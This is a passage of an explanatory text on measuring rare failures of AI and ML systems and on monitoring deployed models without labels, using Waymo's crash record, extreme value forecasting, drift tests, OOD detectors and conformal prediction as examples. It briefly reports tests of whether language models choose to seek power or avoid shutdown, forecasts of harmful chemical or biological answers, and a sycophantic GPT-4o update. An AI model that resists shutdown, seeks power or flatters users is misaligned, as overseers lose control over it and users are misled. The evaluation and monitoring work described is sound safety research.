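After a software update, trials of the old version strictly count toward the new one only if the update did not make failures more likely, and a developer can seldom be sure of that. Restarting the count after each update avoids this problem, but it can make a system look safer than it is if the developers report only the last attempt. Suppose they restart after every failure, and their fixes don't change the failure rate. A system with a failure rate of exactly 3/n has a 5% chance of completing n trials without a failure on each attempt, so it has a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts.

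Conditions can also change, as when the road-sign model went on sale in a foggier region. A million trips without a failure put the overall failure rate below 3 in a million. But a condition that occurs on one trip in 10,000 came up on only about 100 of those trips, so the failure rate in that condition could still be 3%. If the fleet then moves to a place where one trip in ten has the condition, those trips alone could cause up to about 3,000 failures per million trips overall.

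### Waymo's crash record and the freeway ban

Waymo's published safety data cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, while the benchmark for human drivers was 3.77. That is about 182 crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,023 expected at the human rate. Because the count is so large, random variation in Waymo's own crashes adds little uncertainty, putting the reduction between roughly 79% and 85%.

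The choice of benchmark matters more. Waymo builds its benchmark from police records of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same cities, weighted toward the areas where its cars drive most. Waymo also assumes that these records miss 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%, which is still large.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 35% lower in San Francisco and 71% lower in Los Angeles. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small.

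Serious injuries are rarer. Waymo recorded no crashes with a serious injury or death in three areas, so it lists a 100% reduction there. The rule of three gives upper bounds on the true rates, and the table compares those bounds with the human benchmarks, both per million miles.

| Area | Driverless miles | Upper bound after no such crashes | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
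| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles result is good evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer such crashes than human drivers. But a fleet as dangerous as human drivers could easily have matched Waymo's clean record in Atlanta. The combined data from all areas give much stronger evidence, with about 3 serious crashes compared with 58 expected from the benchmark.

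In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic in San Francisco. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones with workers in them, including on May 18. Waymo replied that the construction zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions.

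The order dates from November 11. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that this was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had to halt freeway rides in the state. The company then paused them everywhere else. It had offered freeway rides in five areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The California ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, but its cars still drive on the state's surface streets.

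The ban is consistent with the crash record. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the 82% figure does not measure whether Waymo is safer than human drivers there. Injury crash counts also exclude cars that drive into a closure without hitting anything. Even if a car sometimes did hit someone, the average would hardly change. Suppose freeway driving led to one closure entry per million miles, and one entry in 50 injured a person. The injury rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles, and the reduction would still round to 82%. But the added risk would fall mostly on road workers, who did not choose to ride in the car.

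The crash record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the surface streets where they operate, and the incursions into closures are evidence of a recurring failure in one condition. We can't tell how often it recurs without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly. To show that a corrected car enters fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need its corrected cars to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering any. It should count closures rather than cars, because three cars entered the same closure on November 5.

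### Testing a rare condition on purpose

Waiting for 3,000 closures in ordinary traffic could take a long time, but a company can build them on a test track or in a simulator. Suppose a car meets a certain kind of closure on one trip in 10,000 and fails in 50 of 1,000 targeted tests, or 5%. The closures then add

(1/10,000) × 0.05 = 5 failures per million trips.

An evaluator testing cars on ordinary trips would need 600,000 trips to expect three such failures, and 10 million to expect 50.

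This is a simple case of *importance sampling*, in which the evaluator tests some situations more often than they occur and then corrects for it. Let P(x) be how often situation x occurs in use and Q(x) how often it occurs in the test. If F(x_i) is 1 when trial i fails and 0 when it does not, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) Σ_i F(x_i) P(x_i)/Q(x_i).

In the closure tests, P/Q is 1/10,000, so each failure counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The estimate covers only the situations in the test, so any situation with Q(x) = 0 adds nothing to it, however dangerous. The evaluator has to test ordinary trips separately if they also cause failures.

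The weights are accurate only if the estimate of P(x) is accurate. If closures occur on one trip in 1,000, the true contribution is 50 failures per million, ten times the estimate. Running more targeted tests would narrow the margin of error around the wrong number without revealing the mistake. With 1,000 tests, the margin already runs from about 3.6 to 6.4 failures per million. But if the frequency comes from 10 closures in 100,000 logged trips, sampling error in the logs alone gives a range of about 2.4 to 9.2, so checking more driving logs would help more than running more tests. The staged closures also have to resemble real ones, since a car might recognise a neat row of cones and miss a row with gaps.

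A related method works for events that develop gradually and are hard to set up deliberately. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) used it to estimate how often the PlaSim climate model produces extreme heatwaves. They ran simulations of a summer in batches of 400. At set intervals, an AI weather model forecast which simulations were heading for extreme heat. The program copied those, stopped some that were less likely to reach it, and adjusted each simulation's weight so that the final probabilities remained correct.

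The method's estimates agreed with a reference set of 50,000 simulations for events as rare as one in 50,000 years. An ordinary run of 400 simulations was accurate only for events up to about as rare as one in 50 years. The method was generally more than 100 times as efficient as ordinary simulation for the rarest heatwaves, although the gain in precision for France was only about tenfold.

The method's accuracy depended heavily on how it chose which simulations to copy. When Lancelin and colleagues guided that choice with the current temperature instead of the AI forecast, the estimates levelled off for heatwaves rarer than about one in 100 years, which falsely suggested a limit to how hot a heatwave could get. A developer who guides a safety test with a poor measure of danger could be falsely reassured in the same way. The comparison shows only that the method reproduces PlaSim's statistics,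 which may differ from the real climate's.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Importance sampling requires knowing which conditions are dangerous. When a language model answers billions of requests, people may not know which few will cause trouble. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) try to predict the worst cases from a small sample of ordinary ones.

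Their method relies on the fact that a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt's *elicitation probability*, p, is the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that leads to one bad answer in 500 will probably pass a single test, but its p of 0.2% is still informative. Let p_n be the value of p that one prompt in n exceeds, which is a reasonable forecast of the highest p among n prompts. A test with 1,000 prompts can measure p_100 directly, but estimating p_100,000 requires extrapolation.

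For this they turn to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume that the scores have the shape called Gumbel. The share of prompts above a high score then follows

log P(score > ψ) = b − cψ,

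where b and c are constants that they fit to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share equal to 1/n and solving for p gives

−log p_n = K n^(−1/c), with K = e^(−b/c).

So −log p_n shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In the invented example below, it halves.

| Number of prompts, n | −log p_n | p_n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 8% |
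| 100,000 | 1.25 | 29% |

In a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst prompt would produce the behaviour less than 1% of the time, but among 100,000 prompts, one would probably produce it more than a quarter of the time.

To check such forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and measured how likely several Claude models from 2024 were to give a particular harmful answer to each prompt. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability of that answer among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Some misses were very large, since the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of a factor of about 250. Forecasts that are too low are the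 worse kind of error for a safety decision, and the bell curve gave them 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme value method.

The advantage was smaller in a test of ordinary use. Jones and colleagues gave a model many sets of instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power or avoid being shut down. When no instructions in the small test had made the model prefer that option, the forecasts of the option's highest probability were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for forecasts based on the bell curve.

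A deployment can be risky even if no single prompt is. The probability of at least one bad answer to n prompts is

1 − Π_i (1 − p_i).

If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad answer, this comes to 63%.

The forecasts depend on the test prompts coming from the same source as the prompts the model receives in use, which stops being true when attackers adapt or customers find new uses for the model. The ten highest scores must also come from the same tail as the rare failures being forecast. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and no test prompt contains it, the fitted line will not reflect that failure. The experiments extrapolated to at most 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas a forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion would extrapolate by a factor of a million.

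Such a fit can be very uncertain. In the later heatwave study, Lancelin and colleagues applied extreme value theory to samples of 400 simulated summers, and the range of estimates included the true frequency. But for heatwaves expected about once in 10,000 years, that range was up to four times as wide as the range from their own method, and the result depended heavily on which summers were in the sample.

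### What rules demand

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe require any failure that would destroy a large airliner to be "extremely improbable", which official guidance interprets as no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this figure from past accident rates. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems, or about one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, so they allowed each one a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours.

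By the rule of three, demonstrating in flight that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. Engineers instead estimate a system's failure rate from the measured rates of its components, and add backups. If two independent units each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. But if 1% of failures affect both units at once, the chance rises to about one in 10 million. Neural networks trained on similar data often fail on the same inputs, which is a serious obstacle to using one as a backup for another. For conventional software, aviation guidance requires stricter specification, review and testing the more harm a fault could do, rather than a failure probability.

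Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, and limit harmful feedback loops if it keeps learning after release. The Act sets no maximum failure rate and largely leaves the amount of testing to technical standards.

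These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but that year EU legislators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. Cars and aircraft come under separate EU laws, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly.

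## Detecting failures in use when correct answers are unknown

Article 15 requires systems to stay accurate throughout their lifetime, which is hard to ensure if nobody can tell when accuracy falls. Correct answers can arrive late or never. A streaming service waits weeks to learn whether a customer has left, and nobody checks most of a car's readings of road signs. Label-free monitoring means judging a deployed model's performance without correct answers, usually from its inputs and outputs alone.

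### A change that no label-free monitor can detect

Suppose the rent model receives the same flat twice, five years apart.

| | Input | Model's answer | Actual rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 60 m², north district | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Five years later | 60 m², north district | 1,000 | 1,300 |

If a monitor records only inputs and the model's answers, the distribution of its data depends on the input distribution P(x) and the model f. The error rate also depends on P(y|x), the distribution of correct answers for a given input. If only P(y|x) changes, the error rate can rise to 100% while the distribution of the monitor's data stays the same, so the monitor has no basis for raising an alarm.

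Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with their own monitor in *When to Trust a PFN*. On ten datasets, they reassigned the correct answers by a fixed rule and left the inputs unchanged. Accuracy fell by between 52 and 98 percentage points. On nine of the datasets, the monitor's AUROC for distinguishing shifted batches from ordinary ones stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. On the tenth, the sampling procedure had slightly altered the mix of inputs, and the monitor detected that change.

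Every label-free method therefore has to assume some link between the things it can observe and the errors it can't.

### Tests for drift

The oldest approach assumes that harmful changes also show up in the inputs. A drift test compares a batch of old inputs with a batch of new ones and asks whether both could plausibly come from the same distribution. This is hard to do directly with images, which consist of thousands of numbers, so Rabanser and colleagues compared ways of condensing the inputs first. The best method in their 2018 study used the classifier's own output:

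1. Run the classifier on the old and new inputs and record the percentage it gives each of the K classes.
2. For each class, find the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of these percentages, Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.
3. Raise an alarm if any of the K tests gives a p-value below 0.05/K.

The method was tested on handwritten digits and small photographs with many artificial shifts, such as noise, rotation and missing classes. On average, it detected 47% of the shifts from 100 new images and 79% from 10,000.

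Some of the shifts it detected were harmless. In one experiment, the old photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones from the other. The test correctly found a difference, but the classifier was just as accurate as before. The test even found a difference between the training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of digits, although the two sets are supposed to match. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set.

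Harmless alarms and missed failures both follow from the arithmetic. With n old and n new inputs, a single Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the gap Z exceeds about

1.36 √(2/n).

The alarm threshold is 0.19 for n = 100 and 0.002 for n = 1,000,000. If a share δ of the inputs changes, the true gap can't be larger than δ. Suppose 10% of the inputs change to a kind the model always gets wrong. Accuracy drops by about 10 points, but the true gap is at most 0.10, so a test on 100 inputs usually won't raise an alarm. With a million inputs, a trivial change to one input in 200 can raise one. The alarm depends on how many inputs changed and how many the operator collected, so it doesn't show whether the model can handle the new inputs, which determines the damage.

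Rabanser and colleagues proposed a way to check, with few labels, whether a distribution shift harms a model's accuracy. They trained a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then obtained correct labels for the inputs it most confidently classified as new. If the original model was often wrong on those, they considered the shift harmful. They needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the cases. But if only a few inputs have changed, accuracy on the most unusual ones will be lower than overall accuracy.

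### Scoring one input at a time

A drift test needs a batch, but a car needs to know whether the image in front of it is unfamiliar. Out-of-distribution detectors give each input a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. *SABRE* (2026) describes the main families:

- A confidence score is the highest softmax percentage. The detector flags inputs for which it is low.
- An energy score uses the class scores before softmax, as log[exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)].
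- A distance score measures how far the network's internal representation of an input lies from its representations of the training data. The Mahalanobis version measures the distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for how widely the data normally spread in each direction. Another version uses the nearest training examples.

The farm model gave a cow scores of 12 and 7 and a tractor scores of −3 and −8, and softmax converted both pairs to a 99.3% probability of cow. The energy scores are 12.0 for the cow and −3.0 for the tractor, so an energy-based detector could flag the tractor.

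All three kinds of score rely on the assumption that the inputs a model gets wrong also look unusual to it. A horse on grass at the second farm would probably not be flagged, because both horses and grass are familiar to the model. *SABRE* points out another assumption, that a detector will work as well in use as it does on a benchmark.

Detectors do better when the unfamiliar images are very different from the training images. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), a nearest-neighbour detector with its threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted 34% of images from collections unlike the training data and 72% of images from more similar collections.

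In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from mistakes in ImageNet. They found 655 photographs in its validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, but is labeled as an electric ray. They paired eight standard classifiers with 21 detectors, again set to accept 95% of familiar images. The best pair accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar photographs. The study also tested models trained on images and text, and every combination accepted at least 51%. These photographs had already misled the people who labeled ImageNet, so they are much harder to detect than most unfamiliar inputs.

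Results outside image classification are worse. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict properties of materials, such as stiffness. In each of 264 settings, they withheld one kind of material from training, for instance all carbides, and measured how well the detectors recognised it as unfamiliar. The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.531, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier trained on materials correctly labelled as familiar or unfamiliar averaged only 0.543, so in many settings the networks' internal representations seem to contain little usable information about which materials are unfamiliar.

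However, the model's error was higher on the withheld materials in only 153 of the 264 settings. Failing to detect a carbide does no harm if the model predicts carbides well. In those 153 settings, distance scores and related methods detected the withheld materials better when the rise in error was larger.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the familiar ones. It correctly flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. The share of alarms that are right is

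95 / (95 + 495) = 16%.

The best standard combination of classifier and detector on the ImageNet mistakes flags 35.6% of them instead of 95%. At that detection rate, about 7% of alarms would be right. For half the alarms to be right at 95% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%. Staff who find that five alarms in six are false may start to ignore them.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

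An operator usually cares more about how many answers are wrong than about how unusual the inputs are. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence on the new inputs. The version of the road-sign model that reports 99% confidence on clear days and 60% in fog would average 83% in the foggy region, which matches its true accuracy. The version that always reports 97% would give an estimate of 97% regardless of its true accuracy. This method assumes that the model stays calibrated after the shift, but Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration usually gets worse as a shift grows.

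### Disagreement between versions of a model

Disagreement is another possible sign of harm. If several versions of a model do equally well on familiar data but give different answers to a new input, at most one of those answers is right. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, used this idea in a monitor called D3M:

1. *Train.* The developer trains a classifier whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score.
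2. *Calibrate.* For a batch of familiar inputs, the program draws many alternative sets of answers from these ranges. It works out how often each set disagrees with the model's usual answers and keeps the highest rate. Repeating this for many batches shows how much disagreement is normal.
3. *Deploy.* The program calculates the same number for a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if it is higher than, say, 90% of the calibration values.

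D3M requires only the model and the calibration values to stay on the device, not the training data, which matters when those data are private medical records. The table shows how often D3M detected three harmful shifts, with a false-alarm rate of at most 10%.

| Shift | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Small photographs, newly collected (CIFAR-10.1) | 40% | 45% | 74% |
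| Tissue slides, another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The drop from 38% to 25% with more data is probably noise, because the standard deviation between training runs on the heart data was 19 to 33 percentage points, which the researchers acknowledge as a weakness. An older method, Detectron, detected the three shifts 82%, 83% and 96% of the time from 50 inputs, but it needs the training data and retrains models during monitoring.

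D3M also did well on hospital records. A model trained to predict death within 14 days, using data from before 2018, lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of older patients, performance dropped clearly and D3M detected the drop.

D3M assumes that plausible versions of the model disagree where the model is wrong. Its versions differ only in the last layer, so they may all rely on the same misleading cue, as the members of an ensemble may. Language models can have a similar problem. In Şenol's long conversations, GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers kept agreeing with each other much more often than they were right.

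### Combining two signals

*When to Trust a PFN* applies a related idea to tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on millions of artificial tables. These models read a labeled table and some new rows, then predict labels for the new rows without further training.

The monitor, called CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the network to stay accurate on a set of labeled familiar rows and to change its earlier answers on a batch of new rows. These goals conflict if the new rows resemble the familiar ones, and the network then does worse on the familiar rows. The network can meet both goals more easily if the new rows are very different, so CALD raises an alarm when the loss on the familiar rows is unusually low compared with 50 practice runs on familiar batches.

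This test still reacts to harmless changes, so Nguyen and colleagues added a drop in confidence as a second signal. They calculate the drop by subtracting the model's average confidence on the new batch from the average probability it gives to the right answer on familiar data. The combined monitor raises an alarm only if both signals do. They tested it on seven shifts they classed as harmless and eight they classed as harmful, using an accuracy loss of about 4.8 points as the dividing line. The figures for the confidence drop alone are averages of their results for each dataset.

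| Alarm rule | Silent on harmless shifts | Alarm on harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining test alone | 50% | 80% |
| Confidence drop alone | 76% | 97% |
| Both required | 83% | 77% |

Adding the confidence signal prevented many false alarms. But a monitor that used only the drop in confidence caught far more harmful shifts than the combined monitor did, and avoided false alarms on harmless ones almost as often. This simpler monitor depends entirely on the model's confidence, so an overconfident model could suppress real alarms. Confidence can also fall much further than accuracy. On a bank marketing dataset, confidence collapsed although accuracy fell by only 4.4 points, and the combined monitor stayed silent on just 23% of batches.

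### Separating population changes from pipeline faults

An operator who knows how the inputs have changed can estimate accuracy by reweighting old labeled cases. Each case gets the weight P_new(x)/P_old(x). For the road-sign model, foggy images made up 5% of the old cases and make up 40% of the new ones, so each gets a weight of 0.40/0.05, or 8. Each clear image gets 0.60/0.95, or 0.63. The weighted accuracy is 83%, which is correct for the new mix of images. This method assumes a covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and labels does not.

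Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show how a faulty data pipeline can break that assumption. Their main example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded listening might fall because people are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. It might also fall because the software failed to match some customers to their listening records and filled in zeros. Those customers are as loyal as before, but reweighting treats them like the old customers who had really stopped listening. After a change in behaviour, reweighting's estimates of the model's F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed departures and false alarms) were off by 0.01 on average. After a matching failure, the average error was 0.16.

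Their method reproduces both kinds of change on old cases with known answers:

1. Record how the pipeline produces each input, for example whether it found a customer in the profile table.
2. Compare these records with older ones to identify faults.
3. Reproduce the faults in the old cases, for example by removing ages at the current rate and filling the gaps as the live pipeline does.
4. Weight the old cases to match the current mix of customers, using only data the faults did not affect.
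5. Run the model on the altered cases and compare its predictions with the known answers.

Leest and colleagues added artificial faults to real datasets, where they could check the estimates. The table gives the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when the fault was missing data.

| What the estimate accounts for | 12 public datasets | Streaming customers | Loan defaults |
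|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Population change | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Pipeline fault | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| Both | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The same approach can estimate how much each repair would help. In a simulated 12-week run of the streaming model, the profile lookup failed for many customers in week 6, but repairing it would have helped little. A fault in how the pipeline classified payment methods looked smaller but did more damage.

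These tests were easier than real monitoring, because the researchers introduced the faults themselves and in the main experiments told the method which ones were present. The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled. The artificial faults did not cause that fall, and it remains unexplained. A concept shift is one possible explanation, since reweighting assumes that the relation between inputs and answers has not changed. The true labels arrived 37 days after each prediction, so a real operator would have learned of the fall more than a month late.

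### Declining to answer

A model can limit the damage from errors through abstention, which means declining a case or passing it to a person. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the error rate among those. If it answers only when its confidence is at least t,

coverage = P(confidence ≥ t) and risk = P(wrong | confidence ≥ t).

A risk-coverage curve shows how a model's error rate on the cases it answers changes with the share of cases it answers. Suppose a model would get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong if it answered all of them.

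| Cases answered, most confident first | Errors among them | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10.0% |
| 950 | 65 | 95% | 6.8% |
| 850 | 35 | 85% | 4.1% |
| 700 | 15 | 70% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 5 | 50% | 1.0% |

The risk would stay at 10% if the model declined cases at random, and would reach zero at 90% coverage if its confidence perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones. Yu and colleagues scored their materials detectors on a similar scale, where 0 means no better than declining at random and 1 means always declining the worst predictions first. The detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37.

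A risk-coverage curve measured before release may not hold after a shift. If the road-sign model that reports 60% confidence in fog declines to answer on all foggy images, its risk in the foggy region stays at 1% and its coverage falls from 95% to 60%, which is a useful warning. But the model that recognises cows by the grass keeps its 95% confidence at the second farm, so it answers on every image and is wrong half the time.

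### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction lets a model give a set of possible answers instead of declining. The operator chooses an error rate α, say 5%, and collects n labeled cases that the model was not trained on. For each one, the operator calculates the score

s = 1 − (the model's confidence in the right answer)

and finds the cutoff q, which is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score. With 999 cases, this is the 950th. If q is 0.85, the prediction set for a new input contains every answer with a confidence of at least 15%. A clear sign might give {30}, and a blurred one {30, 50, 80}.

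The set contains the right answer with at least 95% probability, even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. The proof requires only that the new case and the 999 old ones are exchangeable, meaning every order of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950.

Shift breaks exchangeability. Suppose the sets contain the right speed limit for 97% of clear images and 57% of foggy ones. With 5% fog, the average is 95%, as promised. With 40% fog, it is

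0.60 × 97% + 0.40 × 57% = 81%.

The sets look the same as before, although the guarantee no longer holds. Even without a shift, the 95% guarantee applies to the average over all cases, not to fog alone.

CALD uses the same ranking argument, but to limit false alarms. With 50 practice runs and a 5% threshold, the false-alarm rate is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%. Shift can't break this guarantee, because an alarm only counts as false here if there has been no shift.

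### Labeling a small random sample

The simple alternative is to label a random sample of cases and count the system's mistakes. This works for every kind of shift, including concept shift, because it assumes only that the sample is random and the labels are correct.

To detect a fall in accuracy from p₀ to p₁, an operator needs about

n = [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

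labels. The constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the fall. For a fall from 95% to 90%, n is about 150. Errors come in whole numbers, so the exact probabilities differ a little. An alarm at 13 or more errors in 150 has a 4% chance of being false and a 75% chance of catching the fall. With 300 labels and an alarm at 22 errors, the chances are 5% and about 95%. At a minute per label, that is five hours of work, which many organisations could afford every month.

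Smaller falls in accuracy take many more labels to detect. Detecting a fall from 95% to 94% takes about 3,100 labels. A random sample also contains few rare cases. If fog makes up 1% of images, an operator needs about 15,000 random labels to get 150 foggy ones, so it is better to sample foggy images separately.

Repeated checks add false alarms too. An operator who checks 150 new labels every week, with a 4% chance of a false alarm each time, has about an 88% chance of at least one in a year. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a statistical bound that stays valid however often the operator looks. They also reduce the number of labels needed by having a second model guess the right answers for unlabeled cases. In its simplest form, their estimate of the error rate is

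guessed error rate on unlabeled cases + (true − guessed error rate on labeled cases).

If the second model's guesses imply a 7% error rate on labeled cases where the true rate is 10%, they are 3 points too low. If they imply 8% on the unlabeled cases, the corrected estimate is 8 + 3 = 11%. This correction removes the bias in the guesses, so the limit on false alarms holds even if the second model is poor.

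In an experiment with increasingly noisy photographs, the monitor received one labeled and 15 unlabeled images at each step. The average error rate since the start passed the allowed limit at step 600. The combined method, which used both labeled and unlabeled images, raised an alarm at about step 760. A monitor that used only the labels raised one at about step 800, and a monitor with no labels never did. In a test on a language model's answers to questions, the error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the labels-only monitor at about step 530.

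The unlabeled cases therefore helped, but much less than having some labels did. Both delays were long partly because the method tracks the average since deployment, so a long period of good performance can hide a recent drop. In their standard setup, the researchers also allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, more than many operators would accept.

Operators can't label some cases, such as new loans, until the outcome is known. Until then, label-free methods may be the only early warning, and operators can later use the labels to check whether the warning was right.

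### Shadow runs and rollback

When an alarm goes off, the operator can switch to a fallback or warn the people who use the predictions, both of which Leest and colleagues mention. The operator can also roll back to an earlier version. This works well when an update caused the failure, as with OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o, but only if the operator has kept the old version ready to run. If the world has changed, the old version will probably be no better, and if the data pipeline is broken, both versions receive the same bad inputs.

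Before switching to a new version, an operator can compare it with the old one in a shadow run, where the new version receives the same live inputs but nobody acts on its answers. The operator only needs to label the inputs on which the versions disagree, because the difference in accuracy depends only on those. Suppose they disagree on 300 of 10,000 inputs, and the labels show that the old version was right on 200, the new one on 80, and neither on 20. The old version is then (200 − 80)/10,000, or 1.2 percentage points, more accurate. The comparison doesn't show how accurate either version is, because both may be wrong on many of the 9,700 inputs where they agree. To estimate that, the operator also has to label a random sample of those inputs.
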